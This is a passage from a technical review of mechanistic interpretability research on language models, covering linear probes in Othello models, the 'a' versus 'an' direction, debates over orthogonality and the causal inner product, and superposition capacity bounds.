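The linear probes could fail on black/white labels and succeed on mine/yours labels because color depends on the product of two variables. Let *m* be 1 if a piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. If we plot *m* against *t*, the black cases are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white cases at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates black from white. A model can therefore have a direction for *m* and another for *t* without having one for color. The non-linear probes succeeded because their hidden layer can combine *m* and *t*.

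There is also a good reason for the model to use "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study with almost identical accuracies, notes that the rules for legal moves depend only on which pieces belong to the player and which to the opponent. With these labels, the same rule works for both sides.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model used the directions. To change the owner of a piece, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square to the hidden states, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 when they left the hidden states alone. This is strong evidence that the model uses the directions, but it may not always need the board. In the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared at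 an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found the board layout in seven other language models that they trained on the game.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Kim and Lee's experiments on the English article are unusually complete, because they test all four claims on the same property.

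To label tokens by their first sound, Kim and Lee scanned up to 500,000 Wikipedia articles and counted how often each token directly followed "a" or "an". They kept a token if it did so at least 30 times and the preceding word was the same in at least 95% of those cases. They labeled tokens that mostly followed "an" as starting with a vowel sound and the rest as starting with a consonant sound. Kim and Lee then trained the probe on words whose spelling agrees with the label and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university".

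The probes got nearly every exception right, missing only "heir" and "honors" in Qwen and the fragment "hei" in Gemma. Neither first letters nor memorization can explain this, because every exception has a misleading first letter and none were in the training set. There is some doubt about whether a linear probe could read spelling from token embeddings at all, because *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier failed to extract a token's letters and that a non-linear one was needed.

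The direction was also stable. When Kim and Lee refitted the probe on 200 random resamples of the training words, the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.99 with the original.

To test whether the property lies on one direction, they removed the direction from every embedding and trained a new probe.

| Model | Original probe | New probe after removal | New probe with shuffled labels |
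|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.9% | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 99.9% | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma | 99.9% | 51.7% | 56.9% |

These accuracies are for ordinary words and were measured by repeatedly holding out a fifth of them. Consonant words outnumber vowel words by about four to one, so the researchers set the baseline by shuffling the labels 200 times instead of assuming 50%. In all three models, the new probe did worse on the real labels than on shuffled ones. These oddly low scores may be a side effect of using the later test's held-out words to find the removed direction. Either way, there was no sign of a second direction.

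On the exceptions, the new probe got 73% right for Llama, but a probe that always predicted "consonant" would do about as well, because about 71% of the exceptions start with a consonant sound. Kim and Lee also trained a probe with a hidden layer and scored it with both classes weighted equally. Its score fell from between 98% and 100% before the removal to between 49% and 54% after it.

The choice between "a" and "an" is about as close to a single direction as anything in this literature. By contrast, a non-linear probe still predicted gender in GloVe with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds of removal.

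The evidence that the models use the direction comes from the invented-token test, a computer version of a 1958 experiment in which children formed the plurals of made-up words like "wug". As the first section described, moving 500 artificial embeddings along the direction shifted the models from "a" to "an". These embeddings were about as far from the average word as real ones are, but none was close to any particular word. In Llama, the average cosine between an artificial embedding and its nearest real token was 0.23, compared with 0.68 between a real word and its nearest neighbor. So the models weren't simply treating an invented token as a familiar word and copying that word's article. Nearly all the tokens got "a" at one end of the range, and most got "an" at the other. The preference for "an" was weaker, probably because "a" is much more common in English.

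### Looking ahead to the next word

In ordinary writing, a model has to choose the article before producing the word that determines it. Kim and Lee therefore fitted a linear map *W* from the hidden state just before the article to the final hidden state one position later, where the model predicts the word after the article. In the late layers, the mapped state's five most likely words included the correct one about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. Kim and Lee used only passages in which the model's first choice was right for both the article and the next word, so the 90% figure does not measure how often models look ahead in general.

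They had required *W* to be orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles and that its transpose *W*ᵀ reverses it. This allowed them to carry the article direction *d* back to the earlier position:

*s* = *W*ᵀ*d* / length of *W*ᵀ*d*.

They then took 1,000 passages where the model was about to write "a" and 1,000 where it was about to write "an", and replaced the hidden state's component along *s* with the average for the other article. At the best layer, this flipped 84% to 90% of the choices, depending on the model. General damage to the hidden state probably doesn't explain the flips, because they went both ways. In a much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the intervention turned "a" into "an" in 79.7% of cases and "an" into "a" in 92.5%.

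Hanna and Ameisen reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They gave Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant", and looked for internal features that represented the coming word. Turning these features off made the models worse at producing "an", and boosting them fivefold made "an" much more likely where a model had wrongly preferred "a". Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, which suggests that the models produce "a" by default and switch to "an" only when features like these promote it.

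In these tests the smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", and only models with 14 billion or more reliably chose "an". Kim and Lee's results for models of one to three billion parameters are compatible with this, because they selected passages in which the model already had the article right. Their flip rates describe how models make a correct choice, not how often they make one.

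### Other languages

Kim and Lee repeated the invented-token test in four other languages, with a different model and a newly trained direction for each.

| Language | Forms | What decides the form | Choices flipped by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | a / an | First sound of the next word | 84–90% |
| French | le, la / l' | First sound of the next word | 74.9% |
| Italian | un / uno | Opening sounds of the next word | 66.3% |
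| Korean | eul / reul | Whether the word before ends in a consonant | – |
| Turkish | -de, -te / -da, -ta | Last vowel of the word before | – |

Moving the invented tokens along the direction changed the preferred form in all four languages. The last column gives results for the experiment on looking ahead, which doesn't apply to Korean and Turkish because the word comes first and is already in the context. The flip rates for French and Italian are lower than for English but still large. Neither the French nor the Italian model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the effect doesn't depend on weight tying.

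The results show that models can learn many rules of this kind. But each direction was fitted separately to one choice between forms in one language, so the results don't show a general axis for sound.

### Sound, or only the article?

Kim and Lee call the English direction phonological, meaning that it has to do with the sounds of words, but their labels only record which article a word takes. The exceptions show that the direction doesn't track spelling. It could still track either whether a word starts with a vowel sound or whether it goes with *an*.

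There is also a reason to expect the second kind of direction in any good language model. After writing "an", the model has to make thousands of words more likely and thousands of others less likely. In Park and colleagues' analysis, the log-odds between two words depend on the inner product of the hidden state with the difference between their unembedding vectors. If the vectors for all the words that go with "an" are shifted along one shared direction, a single change in the hidden state adjusts the odds of all those words at once. Training would favor such a direction even if the model represented nothing else about pronunciation. This would also explain why the property is so neatly one-dimensional.

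Words whose pronunciation varies could help separate the two readings. Americans usually write "an herb" and the British "a herb", because only the British pronounce the h. But words with mixed usage tend to fail the 95% rule, so the procedure leaves out many of the most informative cases. Kim and Lee acknowledge that labels from a corpus may be imperfect stand-ins for sound. Probes with labels from a pronouncing dictionary, such as the phoneme probes in the section on rhyme, provide better evidence for sound itself.

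### Asking the model

In their last experiment, Kim and Lee asked the model whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound or, in another version, a consonant sound, and told it to answer yes or no. If the direction represented sound in general, moving the tokens along it should have changed these answers as well as the article. But the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" changed only a little, and not consistently in the way expected.

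Probes can often read information in a model that its answers don't reflect. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on a Llama model identified which capabilities a request called for. They got all three parts of the classification right 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's own answers, even with four worked examples in the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap for yes/no questions about which of two things causes the other. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) compared 21 models' answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences, and found no evidence that they had special access to their own knowledge. These results seem to justify the warning in the title of *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023).

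Sometimes a model's answers don't reflect information that a probe can find simply because the model is biased towards one answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to every question about whether an argument was valid. A probe on its hidden states ranked valid arguments above invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also ranked them quite well, at 0.887. The information had therefore reached the output, but the bias towards "yes" was too strong for it to change the answer.

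A bias of this kind is a less convincing explanation for Kim and Lee's result, because they measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as well as the final answers. A shift too small to change the answer should still have been visible in the probabilities, unless they were already very close to 0 or 1. Models this small may also be bad at questions about sound even for real words, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about the direction.

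Kim and Lee attribute the two abilities to different kinds of text. A model can learn which article to use from ordinary sentences, but it has to learn how to talk about sounds from passages that describe pronunciation. People use the same knowledge for both, but a model trained on text doesn't need to connect them. This fits the narrower reading of the direction, because if it represents "goes with *an*", there is no reason to expect it to affect an answer about vowels. But the direction could also represent sound without being connected to the part of the model that answers questions, so a wrong answer about sound is not enough to show that an axis is missing.

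## How orthogonality is measured, and against which baseline

Two descriptions of the same model can give identical output and still disagree about whether two concepts are orthogonal. Park and colleagues show why. Take any invertible matrix *A*, meaning one whose effect another matrix, *A*⁻¹, can undo. Multiply every unembedding vector *u* by *A*, and every final hidden state *h* by the transpose of *A*⁻¹, written *A*⁻ᵀ. The score of each token is then

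(*A*⁻ᵀ*h*) · (*Au*) = *h*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*Au* = *h* · *u*,

the same as before. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one version over the other. But unless *A* merely rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space, it changes the angles.

The earlier example with "king" and "roi" shows how large the difference is. Version 1 subtracts half of each word's second coordinate from its first. Version 2 adds twice the second coordinate to the first.

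| | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| queen | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (4, 1) |
| roi | (1, 3) | (−0.5, 3) | (7, 3) |
| reine | (3, 3) | (1.5, 3) | (9, 3) |
| Hidden state *h* | (−0.5, −1) | (−0.5, −1.25) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Angle between gender and French | 63° | 90° | 22° |

All three versions give "king" a score of −1, "queen" −2, "roi" −3.5 and "reine" −4.5, so no test of the output could distinguish the versions.

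The angles between a trained network's vectors are facts about that network, but its starting values or other details of training may have favored some angles over others. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) want evidence that the angles recur across training runs before anyone attributes them to something more general.

### Which changes to ignore

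Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in the transformations they ignore.

| Transformations ignored | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus shifts | Whether differences are parallel; how many dimensions a concept occupies |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and shifts | The above, plus angles and cosines |
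| Rotations, reflections and shifts | The above, plus lengths and distances |

The first row is enough to support the claims that concepts are directions and that a linear probe can read them if its weights change along with the vectors. The claim that unrelated concepts are orthogonal belongs to the second row. A model can therefore have a direction for rhyme and another for topic, but the angle between them is undefined until someone chooses an inner product.

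The distinction also affects how researchers compare probes with steering vectors. Multiplying the hidden states by *A* changes a steering vector *v* to *Av*, but a probe's weights *w* to *A*⁻ᵀ*w*. Because *v* and *w* have the same number of entries, researchers can easily take the cosine between them or steer with *w*. Yao and colleagues point out that either step assumes an inner product, which studies often leave unstated.

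The problem is worse inside an attention block, which compares two vectors, a query and a key, through their inner product. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a memory-saving method, discards stored keys according to those cosines, so it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute exactly the same function.

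### The causal inner product

To choose among the possible inner products, Park and colleagues require causally separable concepts, such as male→female and English→French, to be orthogonal. They write the inner product of *x* and *y* as *x*ᵀ*My*, where *M* is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary inner product uses the identity matrix for *M*. If *g* is the direction for one concept and *f* the direction for any separable one, the requirement is

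*g*ᵀ*Mf* = 0.

This also connects the two directions that the earlier example treated separately. The steering vector *v* must satisfy *v* · *g* > 0 and *v* · *f* = 0 for every separable *f*. *Mg* satisfies both conditions. If there are enough separable concepts to fill the rest of the space, only one direction can satisfy them, so *Mg* points along *v*.

Finding *M* from this definition alone would take reliable directions for thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues use a shortcut based on the vocabulary. If we pick a word at random and learn that it is French, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore assume that, across the vocabulary, a word's component along the steering vector for language is uncorrelated with its component along the one for gender. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, this means

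(*Mg*)ᵀΣ(*Mf*) = *g*ᵀ*M*Σ*Mf* = 0.

Setting *M* = Σ⁻¹ turns this equation into *g*ᵀΣ⁻¹*f* = 0, which is the orthogonality requirement again. Other choices of *M* are possible, because *d* numbers remain free in a space of *d* dimensions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for fixing these numbers, so they take the simplest option.

In the example, the covariance matrix of the four words has rows (1.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.25). With *g* = (2, 0) and *f* = (1, 2), *g*ᵀΣ⁻¹*f* is 0, and Σ⁻¹*g* is (2, −1), the steering vector from before. Version 1 in the first table applies the same inner product by "whitening" the words, which makes their coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Ordinary angles between whitened vectors equal the causal angles between the original ones.

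### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They computed Σ from the whole vocabulary, without using information about which words belonged to which concept, then measured the inner products between the directions for their 27 concepts. Most of the 351 pairs were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions formed blocks, mainly one for verb-form concepts and one for pairs of languages.

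Some of this block structure would appear even if the vectors were random. The pairs accept/accepts and accept/accepted both contain "accept". If the three vectors were unrelated and equally long, the two differences would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the same vector. Translation lists that share French words have the same problem. Capitalization also overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish, which is more interesting because shared words don't obviously explain it. The overlap makes sense because German capitalizes all its nouns and English its proper nouns, while French and Spanish may follow similar rules.

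Most separable concepts in Llama 2 were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, which surprised Park and colleagues. The main exception was frequent→infrequent ("bad"/"terrible"), which overlapped with many concepts it should have been independent of. These overlaps were much smaller under the causal inner product. In Gemma 2B, a model with 2,048 dimensions, the ordinary inner product did not reflect the concepts' meanings at all, while the causal one still did. They suggest this may be due to weight tying, which makes Gemma's unembedding vectors also serve as token embeddings.

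### Mammals within animals

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word is the non-animal version of "dog". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) ext extends the theory to such concepts. It requires that moving a hidden state along the "animal" direction make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. If a direction meets this requirement exactly, all animal words have the same component along it. With a suitable choice of origin, all non-animal words have a component of zero. This gives each concept a vector with a length as well as a direction.

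In a hierarchy of concepts, each level adds a component orthogonal to the level above. Let the vectors for animal, mammal and bird be *a* = (3, 0, 0), *m* = (3, 4, 0) and *b* = (3, 0, 4). The step from animal to mammal, *m* − *a* = (0, 4, 0), is orthogonal to *a*, and so is the difference between mammal and bird, *b* − *m* = (0, −4, 4). The full vectors are not orthogonal to each other, since animal and mammal have a cosine of 0.6, and mammal and bird, which share the animal part, have a cosine of 0.36.

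The researchers tested this in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. In Gemma, they estimated vectors for 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs, roughly by averaging the whitened vectors of the words in each group. The cosine between each parent group's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero. It was not close to zero with the ordinary inner product, so the result depends on the whitening.

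They also added directions of length 1 to hidden states and measured the change in log-odds between pairs of words (mean ± standard deviation).

| Direction added | Change in that contrast | Contrast one level down | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant→animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal→reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid→solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal→food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist→contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete→player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

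Chance could produce much of this apparently clean control of one concept at a time. Whitened vectors have a variance of 1 along every direction, so adding any random direction of length 1 would change the log-odds between two random words by 0 ± 1.41 (mean ± standard deviation). The numbers in the last column are about that size, which means that the odds of a particular mammal word against a particular reptile word typically shift up or down by a factor of around three.

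The large changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers estimated these directions from all the words in each group, including the ones they measured. A word used to compute an average lies partly along that average. Even for two groups of 50 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the same calculation with simple averages gives a change of about 9.

A better test uses words left out of the estimate. When Park and colleagues held out 30% of each group, the held-out words had close to the predicted component along the group's vector, and random words had close to none. When the researchers shuffled the tokens' vectors, the held-out words' component also fell to about zero. So the words in each category share a direction, but this test doesn't show what the angles between those directions mean.

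### Joy, sadness and nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal, so orthogonality reveals little about what a model has learned. They expand on an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and rerun the original code on material where the pattern shouldn't appear.

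In one test, the researchers used lists of emotion words. They expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but in their plots the joy words were scattered around zero on the sadness axis. Another test used five "categories" of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots looked much the same as those for the animal categories. The animal plots also looked much the same when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one.

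Their theoretical argument starts with an imaginary model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Suppose there are six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions. Declare the first three to be "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and call *a* a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If each whitened token has its own axis, we can represent these categories by averages:

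- blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The inner product of "blegg" with "lant − blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the theory of hierarchies predicts, even though no model was trained on these categories. The product is zero because every lant is a blegg, and any other made-up classification would also give zero.

Gemma has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its tokens exactly orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that it still makes most of them nearly orthogonal, and that the made-up hierarchies will approximately work.

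They make a similar argument about categories with several values. Park and colleagues represent {mammal, bird, fish} as a triangle with one corner per value, and categories with more values as shapes with more corners. Random categories form such shapes too, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, three random vectors almost always form a proper triangle, and a fourth almost never lands inside it.

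The objection also applies to the choice of concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different playing cards, so a single pair of words may not isolate one concept. Concepts such as truthfulness have no single-token pairs.

### What chance produces

To work out the cosine that two random directions would have, rotate the space so that one of them is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other, a random vector of length 1. Its *d* squared coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

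1/√*d*.

The cosine between two random vectors in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 for Llama 2's 4,096. In Gemma, about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.043 and 0.043, or angles between 87.5° and 92.5°. Some larger values are likely when a study compares many pairs. Among the roughly 175,000 pairs that 593 random vectors form, the largest cosine would be around 0.10.

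The small Llama model in which McLaughlin and colleagues found directions for 44 speech sounds also has 2,048 dimensions, so the typical cosine between two random directions, 1/√*d*, is about 0.02. A cosine of 0.02 between one of the speech-sound directions and a topic direction would therefore be no evidence that the model represents sound and meaning separately. This formula is accurate only if the vectors spread out equally in all directions. Unwhitened vectors often don't, which makes chance overlaps larger, and a control that shuffles the labels or the vectors is then a safer baseline.

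According to Golechha and colleagues, cosines would need to be clearly smaller than 1/√*d* to show more orthogonality than chance. A single small cosine isn't enough, because about 7% of random pairs in Gemma have a cosine within 0.002 of zero. Researchers would have to show that many cosines cluster around zero more tightly than those of random pairs, or find a quantity that isn't zero for random vectors and show that it is zero for the trained ones.

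### The reply and the added controls

In the comments on the first post, Kiho Park pointed out that the plot of joy against sadness didn't contain a vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for both from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.2246, ten standard deviations above chance. The vectors therefore overlapped, as two kinds of emotion should if they share a parent concept, and were neither opposite nor orthogonal.

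In emails that Golechha summarized in the same thread, the original researchers added that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so they saw no reason to expect opposite vectors. Golechha remained worried about steering. But under the theory, one steers a model between the two emotions by adding or subtracting the difference between their vectors, which works in both directions even when the vectors overlap.

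A reader suspected that the words ChatGPT had picked weren't random enough, because they depended on how ChatGPT generates text. The reader instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. Groups of these tokens still formed the expected shapes, but their corners were closer to the center than those of the animal categories.

Park agreed that the first version of the study lacked baselines. The revised version, published at ICLR 2025, has several. One replaces each parent with a random category, and the cosine between the parent and the step to the child is then far from zero. This control is weaker than it sounds, because if *p* and *c* are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between *p* and *c* − *p* is −0.71. This happens because *p* appears in both with opposite signs.

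Shuffling the vectors among the tokens is a fairer test. A shuffled "child" might contain dog, sandwich and running, and its "parent" the same three words plus France, scientist and diamond. The cosines were still close to zero, which at first supported the objection. In an appendix, Park and colleagues derive this result from the fact that the parent's list contains the child's, which is the blegg argument in a different form.

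They then reduced the overlap by estimating each vector from its own random 70% of the words. The shuffled cosines moved to about −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near zero. Random vectors should give roughly −0.2, because the two samples no longer contain quite the same words. With simple averages and a parent list twice as long as the child's, the expected cosine is −0.24.

The real vectors can pass this test only if different samples of animal words give nearly the same animal vector, so the words must have something in common. The test also suggests that mammals, as a group, lie about as far along the animal direction as birds do. These are real findings about the model, but they are weaker than the claim that it arranges its concepts at right angles.

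The clearest departures from chance were overlaps between categories with the same parent, such as mammal and bird, whose cosines were substantial in the trained model and near zero after shuffling. Yao and colleagues also conclude that near-orthogonality alone can't identify what a model has learned, and that the dispute is about which inner product is supposed to support the claim.

### Right angles from word counts

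*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Nava and Wyart (2026), offers an explanation for why some of these right angles should appear. The closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they occur near each other in text. Nava and Wyart assume that this association depends only on the number of steps between the words. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted formula is

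*F*(*n*) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235*n*),

so each extra step reduces the association by about 71%. Word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, chooses vectors whose inner products approximate such associations.

The contrast between plants and animals, flower + tree − bird − fish, has an inner product of exactly zero with the finer contrast bird − fish, even without whitening. "Flower" is four steps from both "bird" and "fish", so its contributions to the inner product cancel, as do those of "tree". The contributions of "bird" and "fish" cancel because the two words are in symmetrical positions. In real text the symmetry is only approximate, so the contrasts are only approximately orthogonal.

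Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. The principal components, which are the directions along which the words varied most, separated broad branches of the tree first and finer ones later. Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so their angles are not evidence that the concepts are orthogonal, but their alignment with the branches is informative. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust but doesn't require exactly orthogonal concept directions or any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

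No work yet seems to show the stricter result, that a large set of separable concepts has cosines clustered around zero more tightly than 1/√*d*. Most of this work also concerns single tokens at the output, because Park and colleagues' method for estimating the inner product applies only to the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to earlier layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", by fitting linear maps from a child's hidden state to its parent's. It treats the ability to recover or steer the parent as separate from any claim about geometry. Meter depends on hidden states throughout the network, and there is no agreed inner product for testing whether the direction for stress is orthogonal to any other.

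## Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions that are all at right angles to one another. Suppose *v* is orthogonal to *a* and *b* but is also a combination of them, *v* = α*a* + β*b*. Then *v* · *v* = α(*a* · *v*) + β(*b* · *v*) = 0, so *v* has zero length and can't be a direction. Each new orthogonal direction therefore needs a dimension that the earlier ones don't use, and *d* directions use them all.

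The version of Llama 2 in Park and colleagues' experiments can have at most 4,096 exactly orthogonal concept directions. Its vocabulary alone has 32,000 tokens, and it also has to represent people, places, topics and grammar. If it stores all of these as directions, many of them can't be exactly orthogonal to each other.

Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave what they believed was the first unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *d*, so there can be many more directions than dimensions. But superposition causes interference, which is the error in reading one concept when another is present. There is little interference when concepts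 are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given text.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues' network receives a list *x* of made-up concept values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector *h* and then tries to restore it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

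Each column of *W* is one concept's direction, *b* is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared errors, weighted by each concept's importance. With five concepts and two dimensions, the result depends on how often the concepts are absent.

| Share of the time each concept is absent | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important concepts at right angles; the other three dropped |
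| 80% | Four concepts in two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair; the fifth dropped |
| 90% | All five concepts, arranged as a pentagon |

Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than two concepts, because the interference from an extra concept hurts performance more than representing it helps. The ReLU removes negative interference whenever only one concept is present, and a negative constant in *b* can help it remove small positive interference too. In the pentagon, for example, neighboring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so one active concept gives its two neighbors small positive values unless *b* pushes them below zero.

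*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two yes/no concepts on a single line. "Mentions a dog" adds 1 to the vector and "is in French" subtracts 1, so a reading of 1 means a dog, −1 means French and 0 means neither. This fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel to 0. If each concept is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, the total squared error averages 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. Storing only the first concept and always guessing "no" for the second gives an average squared error of 0.05, ten times as much.

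In this case, a linear regression on the vector explains only half of the variation in "mentions a dog", however rare the concepts are. But a classifier with a cutoff at 0.5 is correct except when both concepts are present. A poor regression score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things don't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that orthogonal directions also produce such neurons if the directions don't line up with individual neurons.

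### How many concepts fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is about how the network writes concepts into a vector:

*x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ.

Here *z*ᵢ is the value of concept *i* in the text, such as 1 if the text mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't, and *a*ᵢ is the concept's representation vector. The second claim, linear accessibility, is about reading: for each concept there is a probe vector *b*ᵢ whose inner product with *x* is close to *z*ᵢ. Putting the two together gives

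*b*ᵢ · *x* = *z*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ) + Σ *z*ⱼ(*b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ), summing over all other concepts *j*.

The first term should equal *z*ᵢ, so *b*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ has to be about 1. The sum is the interference, and absent concepts add nothing to it because their *z*ⱼ is zero.

Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions *d* a network needs to store *m* concepts when at most *k* are active at once and every reading must be within ε of the true value. The values lie between −1 and 1, and this error bound must hold for every combination of *k* concepts.

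| How the concepts are read | Dimensions needed, up to a factor that depends on ε |
|---|---|
| One linear probe per concept | No more than *k*² log *m*, and no fewer than (*k*² / log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) |
| Any method, including non-linear ones | *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough |

The *k*² comes from adding up many small overlaps. Suppose each probe equals its concept's representation vector and has length 1. If every overlap between two concepts is smaller than ε/*k*, then *k* active concepts together cause an error below ε. The largest overlap among *m* random vectors is roughly proportional to √(log *m* / *d*), and setting this equal to ε/*k* gives *d* proportional to *k*² log *m* / ε².

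The number of concepts active at once matters far more than the total number. With the constants in the proof, about 23,000 dimensions are enough for a million concepts when ten are active at once and ε is one half. If the total rises to a trillion, about 45,000 dimensions are enough. If the total stays at a million but twenty are active, the figure is about 91,000.

These figures are larger than the width of Llama 2 because they assume the worst case, in which all the overlaps have the same sign and add up. Usually the overlaps partly cancel. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, ten active concepts typically change the reading of another concept by about √10/√4096 = 0.05. With a hundred active, the typical error is 0.16, and around 700 of a million absent concepts would exceed a cutoff of 0.5 and be wrongly read as present.

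The non-linear method in the table searches the lists of concept values that could have produced *x* for the one with the smallest total size. It needs fewer dimensions, but a layer of a network can't easily run such a search. A layer can take inner products and apply a simple function such as ReLU in one step. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and such a function to the probes doesn't significantly increase the number of concepts, so the bound for linear probes is more relevant to networks.

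*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many directions can fit in a real model. Guha measured the cosines between Llama 2's token embeddings and took their average plus two standard deviations (0.0645) as the maximum allowable overlap. With that limit, the formula for random vectors gives about 277 directions, and a formula fitted to vectors that a computer had spread apart gives about 40 million.

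The gap between 277 and the 32,000 tokens doesn't support Guha's inference that training packs vectors much better than chance. The 277 is the number of random vectors for which no pair exceeds the threshold, but the threshold was set so that some pairs of tokens would exceed it. For random vectors, the average plus two standard deviations would be only 0.031, so Llama 2's embeddings overlap more than random ones. The estimate of 40 million is also very uncertain, because the fit used at most 32,000 vectors. Guha's simpler formula, which fits the same data almost as well, gives about two billion.

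Storing concepts is easier than computing new ones. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of combinations of the form "both A and B". The weights have to specify the list, and a network with a fixed number of layers of width *d* has only about *d*² weights. The number of combinations can therefore grow no faster than *d*² / log *d*, while the number of stored concepts can grow exponentially with *d*. This matters for rhyme because a model has to use the separate sounds of two words to compute whether they rhyme.

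### Reading concepts that are not at right angles

The interference sum does not require the representation vectors to be orthogonal to one another. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Their representation vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart, and their probe vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1).

| True values (cat, happy) | Vector | Reading with the cat probe (1, −1) | Reading with the happy probe (0, 1) | Reading along the cat representation (1, 0) |
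|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2 | (5, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
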